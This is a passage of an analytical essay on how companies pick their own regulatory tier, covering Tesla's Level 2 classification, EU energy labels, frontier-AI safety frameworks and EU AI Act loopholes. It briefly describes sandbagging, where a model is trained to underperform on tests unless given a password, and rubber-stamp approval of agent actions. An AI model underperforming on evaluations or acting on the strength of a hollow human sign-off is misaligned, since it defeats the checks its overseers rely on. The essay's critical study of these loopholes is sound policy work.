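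The draft gave models that already had approval until January 2028 to meet most of the standard and until January 2029 to meet the data-recording requirements. The industry had a large say in the text. The committee received 1,764 comments from 64 organisations, and Wang lists BYD, Xiaomi and Tesla among the companies that helped to draft the standard. Their engineers know what the systems can do, but the companies have an interest in where the boundaries fall.

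### When the authority adds the plus signs

The European Union's energy label shows that official, precisely defined intermediate labels can cause problems too. A 1992 directive introduced a scale from A, the most efficient, to G. Fridges improved until many were in class A, and buyers could no longer use the label to find the best ones. In 2003 the EU added A+ and A++ for fridges and freezers, and a 2010 directive allowed classes up to A+++ for household appliances generally.

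Unlike "Level 2+", these classes had exact thresholds. From July 2014, a fridge's energy index, which compares its consumption with that of a standard fridge of similar size and type, had to be below 42 for A+, below 33 for A++ and below 22 for A+++. A fridge that just qualified for A+ therefore used almost twice as much energy as a similar one that just qualified for A+++. The names made this information hard to interpret. Separate efficiency rules had by then banned the sale of most new fridges rated below A+, so a buyer might reasonably have thought A+ was excellent when it was the worst class that most new fridges could be in.

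The European Commission concluded that the plus signs had made the label less effective at persuading people to buy efficient products. A 2017 regulation therefore restored the A to G scale, with stricter thresholds. The new labels reached shops in March 2021 for fridges, dishwashers, washing machines and televisions, and in September for lamps. A fridge that had been rated A+++ could now be rated B, C or lower, although it used no more electricity than before.

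The regulation has two rules to keep the top of the scale from filling up again. When the Commission introduces a rescaled label, it should set the thresholds so that no product is expected to be in class A at first and most models will take at least ten years to get there. If the technology is advancing quickly, it should leave class B empty as well. The Commission must review the label for another rescaling when it estimates that further technical progress is likely and that either 30% of the units sold in the EU are in class A or 50% are in A and B together.

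Suppose that 20% of the washing machines sold are in class A and 25% are in class B. The total is 45%, so neither limit is reached. If class B grows to 31%, the total reaches 51% and the Commission has to review the label if it expects more progress. Because the trigger is a share of sales, manufacturers can't change it by inventing a name. The Commission still has some discretion in estimating the shares and forecasting progress, and a review takes time.

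Rescaling also changes what a tier's name means. A "B" from 2021 is not comparable with a "B" from 2019, and for a while shops and buyers had to deal with two scales. The EU accepted this large, announced change to replace a series of plus signs that had gradually made "A" mean less.

### Early warnings in AI frameworks

AI companies also use labels for positions between tiers, mostly because their tests can't place a model exactly. Some of these labels warn that a model is approaching a threshold. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its Critical Capability Levels so it has time to prepare. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels but not the level itself. In response, the company planned to test cyber capabilities more often and speed up work on safeguards.

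From an alert, the public learns that a later model may cross the threshold. The duty is fairly light but sensible, since safeguards take time to build. An alert becomes a way to postpone a decision if the company reports one for model after model and never says what result would count as crossing the threshold.

An alert is useful only if the company also knows how far away the threshold is. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety buffer of six times the effective computing power, so that tests would give a warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer and could not predict the buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly with scale, but said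 that it might need numerical predictions later.

### Safeguards without a finding

Other labels mark models that have a higher tier's safeguards but may not belong in that tier. On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. The threshold concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had clearly ruled out that risk for earlier models but could not do so for this one. It described the step as precautionary and provisional.

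OpenAI did much the same that July with ChatGPT agent, which it treated as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out such help.

These companies accepted the duties of the higher tier without saying that the model belonged in it, whereas a carmaker that uses "Level 2+" wants the higher tier's reputation without its duties. The AI companies can still gain some prestige, since calling a model "too capable to rule out" also advertises it. But they pay for the safeguards, so they lack the usual motive for gaming a threshold from below.

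The label's value depends on the safeguards behind it. Anthropic had described its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, so outsiders could compare them with what the company later reported. The plans included software that screens requests and answers in real time, later monitoring for misuse, and tighter control over access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Eight days before the release, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard by changing a footnote. The footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, but the new version excluded sophisticated insiders in general.

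A company that uses one of these labels postpones a finding on whether its model is over the threshold. "We cannot rule it out" could describe a model with a 10% chance of being over the threshold or one with a 90% chance, and the public can't tell which. A provisional label is also easier to withdraw than a finding, because the company never has to explain why an earlier finding was wrong. As long as the safeguards stay in place, I expect most of the protection to be the same with a provisional label as with a finding.

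The lack of a finding on whether a model has reached the higher tier matters more when that tier can stop work altogether, as OpenAI's Critical tier can, because treating a model as Critical as a precaution could be very expensive. OpenAI did reach a decision on Astra, 25 days after it first said that it could not rule out the Critical tier. If OpenAI had set a deadline in advance, outsiders could have known when to start asking questions.

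In 2025 Anthropic separated a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, from a higher research threshold. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to document the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like.

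Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. Anthropic therefore had a separate duty for models in the intermediate position, triggered by comparison with a named model. Deciding whether a new model is "clearly" more capable still takes judgement, but outsiders can check by running both models on the same tasks.

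Later that month, Anthropic's rewritten policy introduced Risk Reports that cover all its deployed models, so the public no longer has to wait for a model to cross a threshold to learn about the risks. In April the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of those reports. But a report doesn't oblige anyone to add a safeguard or delay a release, so the company still has to decide when a model is dangerous enough to require those steps.

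## How carmakers choose their own automation level

Carmakers assign the official level themselves, so they can keep a product in a low tier without inventing a label. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is the best-documented case. By November 2020, a few Tesla customers were trying out a version that drove on city streets while they supervised it. Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the system was Level 2. The DMV accepted this, so Tesla did not have to follow the state's rules for testing autonomous vehicles.

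### How a company avoids a testing permit

California's vehicle code excludes driver assistance systems from its definition of an autonomous vehicle if they cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator", as worded in a bill on LegiScan, a legislation database. Until 2026 the DMV's regulations had a similar exclusion, under which a vehicle counted as autonomous only if it met SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5. The California DMV's *Proposed Regulatory Text* (2025) shows the old wording struck out.

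SAE levels depend on design intent, so the manufacturer's own declaration determines the level. If the company declares that a driver must always watch the road, the feature is Level 2, the car is not an autonomous vehicle and the company needs no permit. It can then give an unfinished version to ordinary customers, collect data from their trips and improve the software, without training those customers as test drivers or reporting the results to the state. A competitor with equally capable cars and equally attentive drivers needs a permit before its first trip if it says it is building a robotaxi.

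Tesla would have had much more to report if the California DMV had classed its cars as autonomous. According to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla's Public Self-Driving Test* (2022), it would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, and the public could have read the reports. Companies with testing permits also had to report disengagements, when the automation switches off or the test driver takes over. Tesla reported none for 2020, and The Deep Dive quotes its explanation that it had not tested any vehicles in autonomous mode on California's public roads.

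Getting into the lower tier takes almost no money or effort here (c in the notch model is close to zero), because the company only has to write a letter.

### What Tesla told the DMV

In a November 2020 letter, Tesla wrote that City Streets, the feature in the pilot, kept the car firmly at Level 2. Tesla also listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including emergency vehicles, construction zones, road debris and bad weather, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December, Tesla added that the feature would still be Level 2 after its release to all customers. Electrek reported that Tesla expected the functionality to stay "largely unchanged" until then. Truly autonomous features would come separately, according to Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current 'Full Self-Driving Beta' Will Always Be a Level 2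 System*.

On 9 March 2021, Tesla staff updated the California DMV in a call. According to notes the DMV later released (California DMV, 2021), Tesla's pilot had 824 cars, 753 of them driven by employees, and participants had covered more than 153,000 miles. The DMV asked about public claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that the cars would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. CJ Moore, answering for Tesla's engineers, said that Musk's tweet did not match "engineering reality" and that Tesla was at Level 2.

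Moore added that the cars would have to drive one or two million miles per driver intervention before moving to a higher level. The whole pilot had covered less than a sixth of a million miles. But J3016 has no reliability standard. If a company could stay at Level 2 until its system almost never failed, no prototype would ever need a testing permit.

In its follow-up letter in April, the DMV recorded Tesla's position that City Streets was Level 2 and that Tesla would apply for the appropriate permits if it developed features at Level 3 or above.

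### The argument that FSD was Level 4

William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, the engineer who later proposed a definition of "Level 2+", argued in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?* (2021) that the test version of FSD was really Level 3 or 4. They made the same argument in a shorter essay for JURIST, *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021).

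1. A feature's level follows from the design intent for the finished product. A prototype designed for Level 4 is Level 4 even if it drives badly.
2. The same rule applies to test vehicles. Under the 2021 edition of J3016, it is incorrect to classify a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 2 just because a test driver supervises it.
3. A Level 4 feature does not rely on the user to step in, even after a failure.
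4. Tesla described its system as designed for short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".
5. Tesla therefore intended to build a Level 4 feature. If it expected drivers to deal with failures, the feature would be Level 3, which California also counts as autonomous.
6. Only a manufacturer's employees, contractors and designees may test autonomous vehicles in California, and a designee drives the manufacturer's car. Customers in their own cars were not testers in this sense, so Tesla had deployed an autonomous vehicle without a deployment permit.

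Widen and Koopman's argument is weakest where it applies Tesla's description to the feature in the pilot. The description covered what Tesla's cars were eventually supposed to do. City Streets was one feature, and Tesla had told the DMV that the finished version would still need a supervising driver. Widen and Koopman saw Tesla's talk of a "final release" as a way to avoid classifying the test version. But by their own first premise, the level depends on what the finished product is intended to do. They also found no unambiguous statement to the DMV that the test version was Level 2, but the notes of the March call contain one.

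Tesla's answer shows a larger problem with the design-intent rule. SAE levels apply to features, and the company decides where one feature ends and the next begins. It can present each release as a complete Level 2 product and the autonomous system as a separate, later product, so that no release ever counts as a Level 4 prototype, even if software updates gradually turn the first product into the second.

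There was also a legal difficulty, because the edition of J3016 that California's regulations cited at the time did not contain the passage on test vehicles. Smith (2021) acknowledged this in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*.

### What a system does now and what its developer hopes for

Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reached a similar conclusion without denying that FSD was Level 2 in use. He distinguishes a system's functional level, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its aspirational level, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. FSD was functionally driver assistance because it needed an attentive driver, but its name and the word "beta" showed that Tesla was aiming for automated driving.

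Smith argues that testing rules must apply to the aspirational level. California's legislature wrote rules for autonomous vehicles with a test driver on board, and those rules would not apply to any car if a supervising driver were enough to make it non-autonomous. The law requires an autonomous vehicle to be capable of driving without a person, but Smith suggests that a prototype can have this capability without being able to drive *safely*. He compares it to a child who can drive a car, though he admits the comparison is imperfect.

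Smith had been gentler on Tesla in 2016, when he criticised Uber for testing without following California's rules. Uber called its cars self-driving and had them on the road to develop the technology, whereas Tesla's customers used Autopilot mainly to get somewhere. By 2021 Tesla was also using the term "self-driving", and Musk had said a public beta was necessary because internal testers could not try every hardware configuration in all conditions. Tesla's customers still wanted to get somewhere, but he concluded that the company was also using them to test its system.

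Smith disagrees with Widen and Koopman about whether Tesla's customers could lawfully be test drivers. Smith points out that California's statute allows testing by "other persons designated by the manufacturer", so selected customers could qualify if Tesla followed the testing rules. Widen and Koopman read the regulations to mean that customers could not be test drivers and that Tesla needed the permit for deployment.

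Tesla's best reply is that it kept the driver responsible and told drivers so. It warned beta testers that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time" and told them to keep their hands on the wheel. Calling the system Level 4 might have encouraged people to look away from the road in a car that could not respond to emergency vehicles. Andrew Hawkins of The Verge reported in January 2022 that the DMV had also judged the system to be Level 2, based on demonstrations and advice from experts at the University of California, Berkeley, but was revisiting that view.

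The reply explains how people should drive the car, but it doesn't determine what Tesla had to report to the state. Companies with permits have to file reports even though their test drivers must also watch the road and take over. Tesla differed from those companies in its stated goal for the feature.

A rule based on the automation level a carmaker hopes to reach would also be awkward. Under such a rule, a carmaker that collects data from its lane-keeping system and hopes to build a Level 4 car one day might need a testing permit for every car it sells. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), a post on Koopman's blog, instead proposes distinguishing finished products that resemble cruise control from test platforms, for which companies would have to follow SAE's separate guidance on road testing. That would avoid the dispute over levels, but someone would still have to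 decide when a product that receives regular updates is finished.

### One description for buyers and another for regulators

Tesla sold "Full Self-Driving Capability" to customers while describing the same system to the DMV as Level 2. This gave Tesla some of the benefit of a higher tier without the burden. Tesla typically charges drivers $99 a month for FSD, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

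Widen and Koopman thought this put Tesla in a difficult position, because if it denied that it intended to build a Level 4 system, its marketing was misleading. The DMV accused Tesla of false advertising over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and over the promise of trips with no action required. Reuters' *Tesla says California implicitly approved the 'Autopilot' name* (2023) reported Tesla's argument that the DMV had implicitly approved the names by taking no action after earlier investigations.

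An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025, found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the California DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalties, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would apply. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would face no suspension.

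Tesla lost the case, but the decision supported its classification of FSD. The DMV reasoned that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles when Tesla advertised them and "cannot now". Widen and Koopman had cited the promise of trips with no action required as evidence that FSD was Level 4, whereas the DMV took it as evidence that Tesla had misdescribed a driver-assistance system. Tesla could therefore comply by changing its wording, without applying for a permit or reporting any test results.

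The name now depends on the market. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of FSD in April 2026 and said that a car with it "is not self-driving". In October, while seeking approval in other European countries, Tesla began using "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites. Its US site kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Drivers have to supervise the system in both places, so the names probably differ more because of the regulators than because of the cars.

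The classification question has come up again in ride-hailing, where the regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, has been considering whether to treat cars with Level 2 systems like autonomous ones. Tesla (2026) agreed with Lyft that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's autonomous vehicle programmes, because the vehicle code does not class them as autonomous. In the same filing, Tesla said that it had run an autonomous ride-hailing service in Austin, Texas, since June 2025, and that it would accept reasonable rules for Level 2 ride-hailing if the commission considered them separately. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* (2025) reports that Waymo is on the other side of the dispute. Waymo runs driverless taxis under the stricter rules, so it has a commercial interest in seeing a competitor bear the same costs.

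### Does California's 2026 definition close the gap?

In 2026 the California DMV adopted new regulations for autonomous vehicles. The *Order to Adopt* defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that is either "capable of" making the vehicle perform the entire driving task or "designed to" make it do so, with or without a driver in the seat. This definition seems to cover an unfinished system under supervision. To bring such a system under the old rules, Smith had to argue that a prototype was capable but unsafe.

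Two other changes help the DMV. The regulations now cite the 2021 edition of J3016, which includes the passage on test vehicles that Widen and Koopman relied on. The DMV may also use "any relevant information" to decide whether a feature is Level 3 or above, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media sources. It could therefore compare a company's letters with its chief executive's public promises.

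But the definition of an automated driving system is still limited to systems that meet SAE's description of Levels 3, 4 or 5. To apply that limit, the DMV has to use J3016, which bases the level on the manufacturer's design intent. If a company consistently says that its finished product will need a supervising driver, the words "designed to" do not cover that product. The regulations also keep an older rule that a car can be an "autonomous test vehicle" even if a person is monitoring it, but that rule applies only to cars that already meet the definition of an autonomous vehicle.

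The definition of an autonomous vehicle is less clear. Its first sentence requires a car that "is capable of" operating without a person's control or monitoring. The second describes one as "capable or designed with the goal of" operating in a manner that meets Levels 3 to 5. The DMV could argue that either the capability or the goal is enough to make a car autonomous, whatever level the manufacturer declares. A carmaker could answer that the first sentence requires actual capability and that J3016 determines the level.

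The DMV's explanations do not settle this. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) summarises the definition as covering a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating without human control or monitoring, which is broader than the first sentence of the adopted text. The *Final Statement of Reasons* entry on the definition explains only why the department added examples of relevant information. The department's main stated purpose for the new definitions is clarity and agreement with J3016, and its reasons for these particular ones do not mention manufacturers that classify their systems too low.

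The DMV removed the exclusion for driver assistance from its own definition, but it cannot repeal the one in the vehicle code. The statutory exclusion depends on what a system can do, so it protects a supervised prototype better than a system that can already drive alone.

The new regulations therefore only partly close the gap. The DMV may now consider evidence other than Tesla's word, but it does not have to, and Tesla's design intent can still decide the level. Tesla commented on the draft, and the DMV's summary of its comments includes objections to mileage thresholds, reporting and equipment rules but none to the definition. This is weak evidence that Tesla did not expect the definition to affect FSD, since it may have had other reasons for not objecting.

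The naming case has made Tesla's marketing more consistent with Level 2, which leaves the DMV with less evidence of a higher design intent. The Austin service could provide better evidence. If the DMV found that customers' cars in California ran essentially the same software as the autonomous cars in Austin, it could argue that the customers' cars were also capable of driving without supervision. Tesla could reply that the Austin cars depend on equipment, mapping or remote support that customers' cars lack, and the DMV would need technical evidence from Tesla to check this.

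## How AI providers can choose their own legal category or autonomy level

Tesla could sell "Full Self-Driving" to customers while describing it as a Level 2 system in its letters to the California DMV. The EU's AI Act also sorts most AI systems by what their makers intend, but it counts a company's advertising as evidence of that intent. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, the technical documentation, and "promotional or sales materials, and statements". The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name.

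The provider still classifies its own product first, and the law gives it several places to make a convenient choice.

### Where the provider decides

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, puts heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest alone. A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that already needs a check by an outside body under EU law, as many medical devices do. Or its intended purpose may appear in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas that include employment, education, law enforcement and border control. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes classification as a self-assessment by the provider, which national authorities supervise.

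*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that compliance in the high-risk tier can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Fines for breaking the law can be far larger, reaching €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Providers therefore have good reason to look for a lawful way into a lower tier.

Article 6(3) offers one. It exempts a system on the Annex III list if the system is intended to do any of the following:

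- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their reliability or performance at work.

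One product can contain both exempt and non-exempt functions. In the European Commission's examples, software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could be exempt, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" for the official who reads them probably could not. Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions is preparatory work, but recommending a decision on the case is not.

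The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. It has to write down its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database, so there is a record of the exemption. The law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments kept registration mandatory but simplified the information required. A provider can avoid leaving this record by stating the system's purpose narrowly enough to claim that it was never on the Annex III list, because the provider then has no exemption to register.

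*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) warns of "risk hacking", in which providers use their freedom in how they measure risk to get a lower classification. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it doesn't specify how to measure either. Suppose a benefits tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000. The provider could report a 0.1% chance of harm per decision, which sounds small, even though an agency that handles 50,000 applications a year would wrongly reject about 50 of them.

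If the European Commission's reading holds, providers could not use this calculation to leave the high-risk tier. The draft treats the four conditions as exhaustive, so providers could not argue separately that a system's risk is low. They would instead have to argue that a task is "preparatory". That is also a matter of judgement, but an outsider can more easily check it against what the software does.

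### What the 2026 amendments changed

None of these high-risk duties apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation of 8 July 2026 that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027).

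Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and had published only one of the harmonised standards by October 2026. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025.

The Omnibus also rewrote the definition of a safety component, which matters for the product route. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

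The first test gives the provider a lot of control because, according to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the provider determines the intended purpose. The second test limits that control. Suppose a company sells software that sets the speed of a factory robot and describes it as performance optimisation. By purpose alone, the software isn't a safety component. But if a fault could make the robot hit a worker, it is one, however the company describes it. SAE's driving levels have no second test of this kind, which is why Tesla's account of its own design intent could largely determine the level.

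Annex III has no such test either. A system used in hiring is classified by its purpose, without first assessing how much damage it would do if it failed.

### Predicted ways around the Act

Yew and colleagues searched the Act, as an attacker would, for ways to practice avoision, conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. They included only moves that seemed lawful under the text, ran against the Act's aims and would save a firm money. They grouped these moves by whether the firm tries to escape the Act's scope, its general rules (through an exemption) or one of its more demanding categories.

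Yew and colleagues mostly offer predictions. They found little documentation of avoision under the Act so far and rely on precedents from other fields. They also note that courts have not yet interpreted the Act, so some of the moves may not work. The high-risk duties have been postponed to the end of 2027, so it will take a while to see how firms respond to them.

The Act covers AI systems, which it defines as machine-based and as operating with "varying levels of autonomy". Yew and colleagues suggest that a firm could add a "human veneer", a person who nominally makes the decision on the AI's advice, and then argue that the system is no longer machine-based or autonomous. This would barely reduce the risk, because people tend to rely too much on such advice. Legal scholars have described a similar route for medical software in the United States, where having a professional review the output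 can sometimes take a product outside the rules for medical devices.

The argument that a system falls outside the EU AI Act because a person confirms its actions looks weak. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) read "varying levels of autonomy" in the Act's definition of an AI system as covering the whole range, down to an agent that needs a person's confirmation for every action (*AI Agents Under EU Law*). The argument might be stronger if the human review happened outside the EU. A firm could run its AI abroad, have someone there read the output and send only that person's decision to Europe. The Act applies to foreign providers when people use a system's output in the EU, and the firm would argue that Europeans are using a human decision. The drafters foresaw some of this, and a recital extends the Act to output *intended* for use in the EU.

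Yew and colleagues cite a precedent from farming for how companies can move outside a law's scope. When the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to using radiation and chemicals to cause mutations. The resulting crops had similar qualities but did not legally count as genetically modified.

The Act exempts AI developed solely for scientific research, and a firm could label commercial development as research until it is ready to sell the results. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a similar research exemption in international whaling rules. The Act also exempts open-source AI, and a firm might claim this exemption while withholding documentation or limiting access through a restrictive licence. However, the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems or general-purpose models with systemic risk, the two tiers with the heaviest duties.

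Education is on the Annex III list, so a system sold to schools for grading is high-risk. Yew and colleagues suggest that its provider could present it as a general-purpose model with education as one of its many uses. The provider would then face, at most, the rules for models with systemic risk, which Yew and colleagues consider lighter. They note that companies already offer technology described as general-purpose to the education sector. That isn't evidence that these companies want to avoid the law, since such a model is useful in many fields.

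This move also has a legal problem. Nannini and colleagues explain that the Act treats a model and a system built on it separately, with different duties for each. A company that builds a product for teachers on its general model has also supplied a system, and calling the model general does not determine the system's category.

Selective benchmarking could keep a general-purpose model out of the systemic-risk tier, since the Act allows benchmarks as evidence of "high impact capabilities". Suppose a strong model has a 30% chance of scoring below the bar on any one benchmark, and that the results are independent. A developer that tries ten benchmarks has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of finding at least one on which the model scores below the bar, and can then publish that accurate result. Real benchmark scores tend to be correlated, so the true chance would be lower, but the developer still gains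 from every extra test that it runs and doesn't report.

Yew and colleagues' examples of avoision also include sandbagging, in which a developer deliberately makes a model perform badly. Earlier research showed that a developer can train a model to underperform on a chosen test unless the prompt contains a password. Yew and colleagues compare sandbagging with Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced a car's emissions during tests. Volkswagen broke the law, though, so the comparison suggests that sandbagging may be evasion rather than avoision.

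The last group of moves shifts duties to someone else. A provider can describe its product's purpose so narrowly that many customers will go beyond it and take on the provider's duties. A customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also becomes its provider, so it might steer the system with written prompts instead of retraining it and argue that it has not modified it. Microsoft has argued that, under EU data-protection law, a school rather than Microsoft had to give students information about their data.

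### What the Commission's draft would block

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. Several passages address the moves that Yew and colleagues predicted, and the example of a product that ranks job applicants shows how these passages fit together. Recruitment is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, and the provider wants to avoid that classification.

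| Provider's move | Answer in the draft |
|---|---|
| Forbid use in hiring in the terms of service | Not enough if the advertising, examples or overall presentation promote that use |
| Call the product a general-purpose assistant | High-risk if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses |
| Make a recruiter approve every ranking | Does not take the product off the list or earn an exemption by itself |
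| Split it into a CV reader, a scorer and a scheduler | Authorities assess the combination as one system |
| Call the ranking "preparatory" | Fails, because the product evaluates candidates; profiling rules out an exemption anyway |

The third row follows from the European Commission's view that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if that oversight also removed them from the high-risk tier. A person's role can still help a provider show that the software does only a procedural or preparatory task. The fourth row also applies to groups of AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose, even if some of the agents would be exempt alone.

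The provider can still either remove the ranking function, which changes what the product actually does, or exclude hiring clearly and concretely in all its materials. If a customer then repurposes the product to rank applicants, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties. The original company must cooperate and hand over technical information unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one.

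This is fair to a company that doesn't want the hiring business. It works badly if the company writes the exclusion, knows from its usage data that thousands of customers are ranking applicants, and keeps selling to them. A small employer might not realise that it has become a provider, and even if it did, it wouldn't have the documentation to comply. The draft's consistency test applies to what the company has written, so a careful company can pass it.

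The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July 2026, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission extended it by a month and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The wording could still change. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them. Once the rules apply, an authority can order a provider to make a misclassified system comply, and can fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

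### Counting operations instead of asking about purpose

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so carries systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider then has to notify the European Commission and meet further requirements on documentation and cybersecurity.

A training-compute threshold leaves much less to the provider's description of its product, but it creates a notch, where a small change in compute can change the model's legal category. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which is just over the threshold. Leaving out 6% of the data, so that the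 model trains on 16 trillion tokens, lowers the total to 0.96 × 10^25, and the model is probably almost as capable. A developer at ten times the threshold would have to cut compute by more than 90% to get below it.

Yew and colleagues describe three weaknesses that would remain even if nobody trimmed a training run.

Smaller models come to match larger ones over time, so the same ability takes less computation to reach. A fixed compute threshold then lets through models that would have worried the people who set it. Distillation makes this worse. A developer trains a large model above the threshold and uses it to train a small one, which can do nearly as well on relevant benchmarks. If only the small model's own training is counted, its total may be well below 10^25 floating-point operations.

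The total amount of training is also hard to measure when a developer spreads it across many devices, some of them outside its control. The developer may then have a plausible excuse for not knowing that it crossed the threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model as carrying systemic risk when its training compute stayed under the threshold, which provides some protection against all three. But designation requires the judgement about capabilities that the threshold was meant to avoid, which makes selective benchmarks a problem again.

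### Agents and the approval button

The Act neither defines AI agents nor has a category for them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents are AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily high-risk ones. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

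A more autonomous system can therefore fall into a lower-risk legal category than a less autonomous one. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine, choosing stock and setting prices. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The agent had a lot of freedom, but running a vending machine isn't on the Annex III list. An agent that ranks job applicants and asks a recruiter to confirm every step has very little freedom but is high-risk.

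Some frameworks grade autonomy itself. The one by Feng and colleagues treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can move an agent from L5 to L4 by adding an approval prompt, which might take an afternoon.

Whether an approval prompt reduces risk depends on whether the user can assess the proposed action. If an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and a user has to approve each one, the user has 18 seconds per action to read the proposal, remember what the agent is trying to do, think about what could go wrong and click.

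Suppose an agent proposes 200 actions an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. One person can check 30 an hour, or 15%, so the organisation would need seven people to check them all. If 1% of the actions are harmful, the agent proposes 16 harmful actions in an eight-hour day. A single user who checks as many actions as time allows and approves the rest without checking them will catch two or three of the harmful ones. The other 13 or 14 go ahead with the user's approval on record, which may make things worse for the user, who now appears to be responsible.

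The developer could reasonably reply that most actions don't need two minutes. If 190 of the 200 are requests to open a file and take a second each, the user has more than 3,400 seconds left for the other ten, or nearly six minutes per action. Even a hurried user may notice that the agent is about to delete the payroll folder. The 18-second figure shows that the button alone is very weak evidence of how much control the user has, but it doesn't prove that the review is empty.

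An agent that interrupted its user only for those ten actions would offer the same six minutes with far less tedium. It would seem less supervised to someone counting approvals, but its user would probably be more alert when it mattered. Both agents could be L4, with the user as approver, under Feng and colleagues' scheme, because it grades the user's role and not how well the user can perform it. The outside certification they propose would help only if the certifier watched people use the agent.

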